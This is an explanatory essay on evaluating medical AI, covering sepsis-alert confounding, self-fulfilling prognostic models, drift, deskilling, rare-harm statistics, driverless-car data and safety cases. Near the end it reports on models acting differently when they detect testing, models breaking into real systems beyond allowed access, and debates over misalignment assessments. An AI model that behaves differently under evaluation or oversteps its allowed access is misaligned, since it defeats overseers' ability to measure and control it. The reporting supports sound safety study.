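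The researchers accounted for some of this by comparing only patients whom TREWS had flagged and who had not yet received antibiotics, and by adjusting for how patients presented and how ill they were. But patient records, which include measurements such as blood pressure, seldom include how puzzling the patient seemed or how many other people the nurse was looking after at the time.

A modest imbalance in symptoms between the groups could produce the whole effect. Suppose that 10% of patients with typical sepsis die and 20% of those with puzzling symptoms die, regardless of how quickly clinicians respond. If 65% of the quick-response group are typical but only 35% of the slow-response group are, then 13.5% of the quick group and 16.5% of the slow group will die, a relative difference of 18%. The adjustment probably removed some of this kind of imbalance, but nobody can tell how much remained.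 The TREWS result therefore fails Howick's test, which requires an effect to be larger than the plausible confounders could produce.

Randomized trials of other sepsis alerts make a benefit plausible. In a Thai trial that Taj and colleagues describe, 68.4% of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% of the others. But the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46, and the trial had only 574 patients. Reliably detecting a fall in deaths from 15% to 12% would take about 4,000, even if researchers randomized patients individually. The five TREWS hospitals had more than that, so they could have shown alerts for a random half of patients and perhaps settled the question, though some doctors would have objected to hiding a warning they believed in.

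The system has spread without such a trial. The FDA (2026) cleared Bayesian Health's software in April as substantially equivalent to an earlier sepsis tool. The clearance describes the software as an aid to early detection that clinicians should not use as the sole basis for a judgment, and it includes no claim about survival. Healthcare Dive's report on the clearance still cited the 2022 study as its evidence on deaths.

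### Emulating the trial

Miguel Hernán and James Robins pioneered target trial emulation, a more disciplined way of using records, according to *Bringing credibility to observational research in critical care*. Researchers first write the protocol of the randomized trial they would have liked to run, then follow it as closely as the records allow. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* explains that a protocol for studying AI has to state who is eligible, which strategies it compares, when follow-up begins, which outcomes count, how researchers will analyse them, and what staff do when an alert appears. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes an alert that automatically summoned a hospital's emergency team. That is a different intervention from a flag that a doctor may or may not open,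 even if both use the same model.

The time at which researchers start counting deaths can make a quick response appear to save lives when it doesn't. Suppose TREWS flags 1,000 patients, and 10 die within three hours, before anyone has responded. Clinicians confirm the alert within three hours for 700 of the others, but not for the remaining 290. Suppose also that the speed of the response makes no difference, and 10% of both groups die later. If researchers count from the time of the alert, they put the 10 early deaths in the slow group, which then has 39 deaths among 300 patients. That is 13%, compared with 10% in the quick group, so a quick response appears to cut the death rate by 23%. If they instead start counting at three hours and include only patients who are still alive, the death rate is 10% in both groups.

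Researchers could also use an emulation to test whether having alerts at all helps patients, which hospitals care about more. They would run TREWS on records from the year before a hospital installed it, find when each patient would have triggered an alert, and compare these patients with those who triggered real alerts a year later. Both groups would include puzzling patients and patients on busy wards, because patients are counted whether or not anyone responds to an alert. Other improvements in sepsis care during that year could still distort the result, so the method would work best with hospitals that started using TREWS at different times.

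Observational studies do not replace randomization, even though their results often agree with those of trials on average. An emulated trial can have a perfect protocol and still lack the information that explains why two patients received different care.

### When a prediction causes the outcome

Deployment creates another difficulty because people act on predictions, and their actions can change the outcomes. Suppose a score gives each of 100 intensive care patients a 95% chance of dying, although 30 would survive with full treatment. Their doctors trust the score and withdraw treatment, and all 100 die. The score now looks slightly too optimistic, because it predicted about 95 deaths. If its developers retrain it on these cases, the new version will give such patients an even higher chance of dying. Unlike the bail records, which lacked outcomes for people in jail, these records include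 every outcome, but 30 of the patients died because their doctors withdrew treatment.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a less drastic policy can have the same result. In their main example, a cancer centre wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only the patients with the best prospects, those with slow-growing tumours. Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With invented figures for 500 patients of each kind, it might look like this:

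| | Survivors when everyone has radiotherapy | Survivors when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| AUC of the model | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The policy kills 100 patients within six months, and the model becomes better at separating those who live from those who die, because the patients it predicted would do poorly now do even worse. Testing the model beforehand, even at other hospitals, would not have helped, since van Amsterdam and colleagues show that this can happen whether the original accuracy was high or low.

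The centre might notice that the predictions no longer match the results, since the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 60% chance of survival and only 40% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have changed anyone's outcome. Either nobody's treatment changed, or the changes made no difference. So useful and harmful models should both produce a gap between predictions and results. Updating the model, the usual remedy, would make things worse here. The updated model would correctly predict 40% survival, so the gap would disappear and the centre would go on withholding the treatment.

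The proofs cover a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Real policies are more complicated, but this case is enough to show that a rising AUC has no fixed meaning. If the centre had previously treated nobody, and the model led it to treat patients who benefited, the same rise would have been a good sign. Anyone monitoring a system therefore needs to know which patients' treatment changed and how.

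### Warnings that look like false alarms

Acting on a correct alarm can prevent the event that would have shown it was correct. Suppose an AI system flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop organ failure if nobody acted. Doctors act and prevent 30 of these cases, so only 10 patients develop it. A reviewer who reads the records will conclude that 90% of the alarms were false. At a hospital where staff ignored the same alarms, 40% would have looked correct. A manager who compared the two hospitals on accuracy might switch the system off at the one where it was helping to prevent organ failure.

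van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this sheds new light on results such as the poor showing of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan. It probably explains little of that case. The model flagged 33% of the sepsis cases on record. For it really to have caught 60%, about 1,700 of its roughly 6,100 apparent false alarms would have had to be cases that doctors prevented. That is twice as many as all the cases it visibly caught. The argument is a good reason to check what doctors did after an alarm, but a vendor could also use it to excuse almost any failure.

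A hospital can check a score by calculating it for a random sample of patients without showing staff the warnings. This is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the warnings help. If the hospital has no such evidence, the patients in the sample lose no demonstrated benefit.

### Drift

Accuracy also changes for reasons unrelated to how people act on the predictions. Drift is a mismatch that develops, gradually or suddenly, between a model and the patients or practices it is used with. A hospital may open a cancer unit and start admitting frailer people. Its laboratory may buy a machine that gives higher readings for the same blood sample. A new treatment may halve the deaths from a disease, so a model trained on earlier patients overstates the risk for current ones.

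A hospital that has fewer deaths than its model predicts may have healthier patients, better treatment or a warning system that works. Retraining the model makes sense in the first two cases, but in the third it could make the model underestimate the risk to patients like those the warnings saved.

Staff can detect some kinds of drift long before outcomes are known. If a system that normally flags 8% of patients starts to flag 15%, they can check the same day for a changed laboratory code. Early detection matters most when outcomes take years to appear. If the scanner a prostate model relies on starts to produce darker images, staff can notice without waiting ten years. But a change in how well patients respond to the drugs would leave the images and the share of men flagged unchanged, so staff would discover it only from later cancers.

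### Relying on the system and losing skill

Users also change. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it carefully enough. Records from routine use should be the best way to study it, because people behave differently when researchers are watching. Yet none of the 11 primary care studies that Naye and colleagues reviewed reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI, overrode it or relied on it.

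The few figures available for sepsis alerts show no sign of blind trust. Clinicians confirmed fewer than half of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, and staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Ignoring a system that is usually wrong may be rational. Blind trust is more worrying when a system is usually right. If it is correct in 900 of 1,000 cases and clinicians accept its advice in 980, they have caught at most 20 of its 100 errors. The acceptance rate alone cannot show whether they caught 20 or none, so somebody has to review a sample of the advice clinicians followed, including cases where nothing seemed to go wrong.

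Users may also lose some of their unaided skill, as suggested by the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. According to Sánchez, it covered 1,443 unaided procedures by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI. The share of procedures in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment, the odds of finding one were 31% lower.

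With only three months on each side, a seasonal change in patients could explain some of the fall. It is also plausible that doctors who got used to waiting for software to mark growths searched less on days without it. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when software was marking growths for them.

A larger Norwegian study did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

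| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was clearly worse afterwards than at the start. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were 7% lower, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher, which excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate. The less experienced doctors did better with the AI, but most of their apparent later gain disappeared after adjustment.

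The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result matters more to a clinic whose software fails suddenly, and the Norwegian result to a clinic that is considering giving up AI. A simpler explanation is that perhaps the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on AI enough to lose anything, since it did not help them find more growths.

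The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their improvement over time may also have hidden a loss of skill. On average, the procedures in their last phase took place about 17 months after those in their first. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, too few to say much about any of them. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors. For now, skill loss is a reasonable concern supported by one worrying study. Clinics that use AI daily could learn more at low cost by scheduling some unaided sessions each month and recording the results.

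### Using observation to stop a system

Long-term records from ordinary clinics can correct impressions left by trials. Early randomized trials found that AI helped doctors detect more growths during colonoscopy, but Pedersen and colleagues cite later studies from everyday practice that found no such effect among experienced doctors. One of those later studies was itself randomized, so the difference probably reflects who used the software, and under what conditions, more than the lack of randomization. Observation can also detect effects that develop over years, but it often doesn't last long enough. The primary care studies lasted between about one month and a year.

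Detecting harm from an AI system can require data from many sites. A hospital that treats 500 patients with sepsis a year, 15% of whom die, should expect 75 deaths, but chance alone will often move that number by as much as 16 in either direction. If a faulty system caused 10% more deaths, the hospital would be very unlikely to notice the seven or eight extra deaths a year. Twenty such hospitals together would expect 1,500 deaths, give or take about 70, so 150 extra would stand out. Pooling helps only if the hospitals define sepsis the same way and record which version of the software they run.

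Deciding when to stop using a system is harder than collecting data on it, and is best done before anyone has seen the data. A broken data feed or a sudden jump in the share of patients flagged justifies an immediate pause, because the system is no longer the one that was tested. An immediate pause is also justified if doctors are withholding a treatment from patients whom trials have shown it helps, even if the model is highly accurate. Falling accuracy alone justifies an investigation, since doctors may be acting on the warnings and preventing the predicted outcomes. A rise in deaths is the most serious signal and the easiest to misread, because patients may have been sicker than usual. Investigators can check whether deaths also rose at hospitals without the system.

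Pausing a system should usually require weaker evidence than installing it. If nobody has shown that a system helps, patients lose little when a hospital turns it off for a month because of an unexplained rise in deaths. Pausing needs stronger evidence when the system has a proven benefit or has replaced staff who are no longer there to take over. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomizing which clinicians have access to a model as the best way to find out whether it is safe to deploy. Similarly, a hospital group with doubts about a system it already uses can switch it off ward by ward in random order and track whether patients do better or worse.

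## Evidence about rare harms

Twenty hospitals that pool their records can detect a 10% rise in sepsis deaths because sepsis kills many people. Other harms are much rarer. A chatbot might wrongly reassure one patient in 5,000 who is having a heart attack, and a clinic could use it for a year or more without seeing this happen. Unless it is long, a record without incidents is very weak evidence that the chatbot is safe, though the clinic's staff might take it as proof.

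### What a record without failures proves

Suppose a system causes harm in a proportion *p* of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI system causes harm in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5% and no harm is seen, researchers conclude that the true rate is probably lower than *p*. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 cases without harm, the upper 95% limit on the rate is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%.

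In the first clinic study of AMIE, a Google chatbot that takes medical histories and suggests diagnoses, doctors watched every chat live and stopped none of them. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, *The Lancet*, October 2026) describes how patients at a Boston clinic typed their answers to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. The doctor had to stop the chat if someone seemed at risk of harm, if the AI badly upset the patient, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

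The analysis covered 98 patients and recorded no safety stops, so the upper limit on the rate of stops is 3/98, or about 3%. If the true rate were 1%, a study of this size would still have a 37% chance of recording none. At a 3% rate, the 1,452 urgent visits the clinic scheduled during the study would have led to about 44 stops if all those patients had used AMIE. A chatbot that warranted a stop in one of every ten chats would almost certainly have triggered at least one, so the study could rule out a chatbot that dangerous, but not a moderately dangerous one.

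Even the 3% limit holds only if all 98 chats tested the same system. After 50 chats, the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because patients were waiting too long for replies. Each version therefore has a clean record over only about 50 chats, which gives an upper limit of about 6%.

The limit also applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Two such patients passed the screening because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit on their chart, and the researchers removed them during the chat. A clinic that used AMIE routinely would see such patients too.

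The count of zero depends on how an event is defined. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the supervising doctors corrected or added to as many as six chats. Six in 98 is 6%, with a confidence interval of roughly 2% to 13%. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, a doctor later rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility, which made the patient anxious. The researchers concluded that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, pointed out that a study in which doctors supervised every chat cannot show how safe the chatbot would be without them.

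The assumption that errors are independent is harder to meet for AI than for people, because copies of one model share the same weaknesses, while different doctors have different ones. If a chatbot overlooks a dangerous combination of two drugs, it may do so for every patient who takes both. Ten thousand error-free conversations with people who don't take both drugs would not reveal the problem.

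### Comparing two low rates

A clean record also lacks a comparator, so it cannot show whether dangerous mistakes are more or less frequent with the AI than without it. In a trial that randomizes patients individually, the number needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of the bad outcome without and with the AI. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at the usual 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The table applies the formula to an AI system that prevents a quarter of bad outcomes:

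| Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 900 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.15% | 110,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.015% | 1.1 million |

The benefit is proportionally the same in every row, but a trial's information comes mainly from the bad outcomes that occur in it. Each trial would have roughly 200 bad outcomes in one group and 150 in the other, and reaching those numbers takes more patients when the outcome is rarer.

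The second row resembles the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, in which treatment failed for about 2% of patients. Because that trial randomized clinicians, a similar one could need about 31,000 patients in each group, nearly three times as many as the table shows. Few developers will pay for a trial of that size, and almost nobody will run one with a million people.

### Driving, where the exposure became large

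Cars cover enough distance to make some of these numbers reachable. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the upper limit on the rate after a single event is about 4.7/*n*. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take more than ten billion miles.

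Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has covered enough distance to compare its injury rates with those of human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for the company, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving up to January 2025 with human driving on similar roads in the same areas. The taxis had clearly fewer crashes per mile that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

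The comparison with human drivers is open to dispute because the human figures include drunk drivers and people in old cars. Suppose average drivers cause 100 injuries over some distance, 30 of them while drunk, and a driverless fleet causes 20 over the same distance. If drunk drivers account for very few of the miles, the fleet is 80% safer than the average driver but only about 71% safer than sober ones. The right comparison depends on who would otherwise have been driving. Researchers also must estimate how many minor human crashes never reach the police, whereas federal rules require Waymo to report its own. These objections could change the size of the advantage, but they probably couldn't explain a gap as large as the one at intersections.

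The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the average human rate, there would be about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles and about 1.4 in the 127 million miles Waymo had driven by September 2025. Even a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-four chance of no deaths over those 127 million miles. Deciding which deaths to count is also difficult. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died, though the Waymo did nothing to cause the crash. The miles also span many software versions, and they can be combined into one record only if each newer version is at least as safe as the versions before it.

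Medical evaluations seldom cover 100 million conversations. A clinic cannot wait for that many before deciding whether to use a chatbot, so it has to rely on evidence other than a count of harms.

### Near misses

A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are more common than harms, so researchers can count them sooner. If 2% of chats contain an error that could delay emergency care, and one in 200 of those errors leads to serious harm, then one chat in 10,000 leads to serious harm. Researchers can roughly estimate the 2% from a few hundred chats, but the one in 200 has to come from another source and is often a guess.

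Near misses are informative about a rare harm only if they share its causes and lead to it at a fairly stable rate. Brodeur and colleagues describe three times when a supervising doctor spoke up. One doctor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE after it placed a past operation in the future. Poor advice about when to seek emergency care could be fatal, while a wrong date usually would not be. A developer that eliminated wrong dates would therefore reduce total errors without making patients much safer.

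Near misses can also reveal a danger that doesn't show up in injury figures. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Nobody had reported an injury, and even one injured child would hardly have changed the company's overall crash rate. But traffic has to stop for a school bus because children may run across the road, so engineers could tell that the behaviour was dangerous without an injury.

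A rising count of reported near misses can be hard to interpret because it may mean that staff have become more willing to report them. A hospital that punishes people for admitting errors will record few near misses, however many occur.

### Deliberate stress tests

Researchers can simulate dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose one conversation in 500 involves a hidden emergency, such as a heart attack that feels like indigestion. Researchers write 300 such cases, and the chatbot handles all of them safely. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that it fails in at most 1% of hidden emergencies, or one in 50,000 conversations overall. Reaching the same limit with ordinary patients would take 150,000 conversations without a failure.

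The saving holds only if the test cases are as difficult as real ones and the researchers have thought of every kind of dangerous situation. Test cases with simulated patients are often easier than real ones. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, language models playing patients got better results from chatbots than real people did. Researchers also cannot fully verify that they have thought of every kind of dangerous situation. The 300 cases would not show how the AI responds to a patient who describes an overdose as a stomach upset unless someone had thought to write that case.

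Recent AI models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more widespread than the company believes. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will not correct the resulting error.

As with other accuracy tests, a failure is therefore more informative than a pass, and developers can look for its cause.

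### Reports of harm after release

Rare harms often become apparent only after regulators have approved a medical treatment. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none has a particular reaction, the reaction could still affect one person in 1,000. Stegenga argues that researchers also choose participants in whom harms are harder to detect, which would add to the problem. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues followed 222 new treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later received a serious warning or safety alert from the agency, or were withdrawn for safety reasons.

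The trials of RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in babies, were too small to reveal a rare harm. About 10,000 babies received it in trials before its American approval in 1998. It caused a dangerous folding of the bowel in roughly one baby in 10,000, but the condition also occurs in unvaccinated babies, so one extra case in the trials would have been impossible to recognize. Within a year of approval, doctors and others had reported 15 cases to a national database, and health officials had suspended the vaccine. Further studies confirmed the link. The makers of two later vaccines tested each in more than 60,000 babies.

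Reports like these can reveal a harm only if someone notices it, suspects the cause and reports it. Doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects partly because the limb defects it caused were otherwise rare. But errors that follow AI advice usually look like ordinary medical errors. A doctor who learns that a colleague missed a tumour may not know that the colleague used AI, and the colleague may not remember what it advised. An AI system could therefore cause many more errors than a drug causes injuries and still prompt fewer reports.

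Reports alone also cannot give the rate of a harm. Fifteen bowel cases among 20,000 vaccinated babies would be a rate 100 times higher than fifteen among two million, and a widely used product may collect more reports simply because more people use it. Even when the number of users is known, a database shows only how often people reported a harm, not how often it occurred.

Unlike drug companies, AI developers can store what their systems did and search it for events that nobody reported. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that such a search can miss incidents. The company had tested its Claude models on simulated hacking tasks and told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave some of them access and they broke into real systems. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August 2026, the company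 found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a meaningful rate, because the company deliberately searched far beyond the tests in which such a break-in was likely. All four incidents also occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, so they are better evidence of what can happen when a test environment has a particular fault than of how often models break into real systems. Transcripts have a different limit in medicine. A transcript can show that a chatbot told a patient not to worry about chest pain, but someone has to check the patient's health records to learn whether he had a heart attack the next day.

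### Structured safety arguments

None of these kinds of evidence alone can establish a very low rate, so engineers combine them in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument divides this conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

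A clinic could make such an argument for a supervised chatbot. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerously reassuring advice in one chat in 100, the supervising doctor misses one in ten of these errors, and the doctor at the later appointment misses one in ten of the rest. Then one patient in 10,000 would leave the appointment with a dangerous error uncorrected. Confirming that rate directly would take 30,000 chats without a failure, but a few hundred test cases might be enough to check each of the three figures.

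Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently and are all in place when the patient needs them. If the appointment is five days away and the patient has a heart attack tomorrow, the last check comes too late, and the rate is one in 1,000. If the supervising doctor also tends to miss the unusual symptoms that mislead the chatbot, and so overlooks half of its errors, the rate rises to one in 200. That is 50 times the original estimate, even though the estimate of the chatbot's own error rate was correct.

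Anthropic's risk report argues that the risk of a catastrophe is low. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so there are no past events from which to estimate the risk. The report's argument about misalignment, in which an AI model pursues goals that its developers did not intend, has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities. Another is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally without the company knowing. Four lines of evidence support this second claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how the company trained the current models, and tests of those models. Anthropic thinks each line on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

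Four modest pieces of evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they would not all mislead for the same reason. If models could hide their goals from tests, both earlier and current models could look safe when they were not. The four pieces of evidence would then provide less support than they appear to, just as agreement between a doctor and a chatbot is weaker evidence if both miss the same symptoms.

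METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had proved effective. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

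The last criticism matters most for standards of evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a safe model would pass the company's assessment 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 5% to about 0.6%. If a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 4.2%. The company could publish the same results in both cases, so a reader can't tell how much a pass lowers the chance of danger without knowing how often the assessment would miss a dangerous model.

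It is reasonable to accept that a catastrophe is unlikely while rejecting much of the support for that conclusion, because limited capability can make one unlikely whatever a model's goals are. But that reason weakens as models improve. An institution that relied on it would need to reassess each more capable model, whereas good evidence that safeguards work might still apply to the next one.

The review was not an independent investigation. The reviewers could judge whether the stated evidence supported the conclusion, but they could not collect their own. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

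Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside checks of this kind are premature because AI companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions. One useful number would be how often a company's tests catch models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. It would help fill the gap in the calculation above, provided that misbehaviour instilled by training on purpose is about as easy to detect as misbehaviour that arises by accident.

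## Judgments with no agreed correct answer

If a chatbot tells a patient not to worry about his chest pain and he has a heart attack the next day, everyone agrees the advice was bad. With other decisions, people can see the whole record and still disagree about whether the advice was right. Sometimes experts disagree about the facts, as when two pathologists examine the same biopsy and only one sees an aggressive cancer. Sometimes the system predicts something other than what its users want to know. And sometimes people accept the same facts and the same forecast but disagree about which result would be better. A more accurate test may settle the dispute about the biopsy, but not a disagreement about which result would be better.

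### Marking an AI system against a panel

Researchers usually ask several experts and use their joint answer as the reference standard when no later event or better test can show who was right. The experts may judge each case separately and let the majority decide, or discuss it until they agree. Discussion lets one expert point out what the others missed, but it can also lead them to defer to a senior colleague because of rank. The panel should not know the AI's answer, which might sway it. It should also review some cases on which the AI and the clinicians agreed, because otherwise every case that both misread will count as correct.

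Researchers also need to know how far the experts agree with one another. The raw percentage is misleading, since two people who guess will often agree. A statistic known as Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two pathologists examine the same 100 biopsies:

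| | Second says aggressive | Second says not aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| First says aggressive | 10 | 10 |
| First says not aggressive | 10 | 70 |

Two pathologists grade the same 100 biopsies and agree on 80. Each calls 20% of the biopsies aggressive, so random answers at those rates would agree 68% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. It is low because they agree mostly on the easy cases. At least one of them called 30 biopsies aggressive, but both did so for only 10. If each had called half of the biopsies aggressive and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would have been 0.6, so kappas from groups with different mixtures of patients are hard to compare. A high kappa also does not show that the experts are right, because two pathologists who trained under the same teacher may share the teacher's mistakes.

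Because the panel makes mistakes, a test that scores AI systems by their agreement with it can rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose the panel is right in 90 of 100 cases and an AI system in 95, and they never err on the same case. They disagree in 15 cases, so the system scores 85%. A second system that copies all the panel's answers, including its 10 mistakes, scores 100% even though it is right in only 90 cases.

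Such a test can still show that a system agrees with the panel more often than individual experts outside the panel do. This is useful because a panel is usually more accurate than its individual members. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But showing that a system is more accurate than the panel requires evidence the panel did not have, such as how the cancers later behaved.

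### A health score that predicted cost

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what people say it measures. A system can predict its target accurately and still lack construct validity if the target is the wrong one. A well-known example in medicine is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient would cost.

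In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared an algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same healthcare costs, so the algorithm was fair by its own target, cost. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the full study in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a course reader.

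The gap arose because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year per Black patient than per White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including obstacles such as transport and work, and poorer relationships with doctors. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so withholding race could not have solved the problem. A simulation replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until those at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

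The researchers then trained three algorithms in the same way on different targets, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each scored highest:

| What the algorithm predicts | Share of Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

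The choice of target affected who got help far more than it affected how well the algorithms predicted. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758, when the manufacturer worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost.

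The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because people who seldom see a doctor have undiagnosed illnesses. The laboratory results make the finding more convincing, since they have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion. Need is also only a stand-in for benefit. The study did not test the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients would gain most from the programme.

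Doctors corrected little of the bias. They could decide whether to enrol patients with somewhat lower scores in the programme, but only 19.2% of those enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with the same scores had been picked at random.

### Foster care as a stand-in for danger

Child protection agencies face a similar problem. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a risk score since 2016 to help staff decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the score estimates the probability that safety problems will lead a judge to order the child's removal from home within two years. Removal is stronger evidence of danger than most of what an agency records, but it also depends on the agency's actions. A child in danger whom nobody investigates will probably stay at home, while an agency that already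 watches a family closely may find problems it would have missed in another family. A score can therefore predict removals well partly because it reflects the agency's habits.

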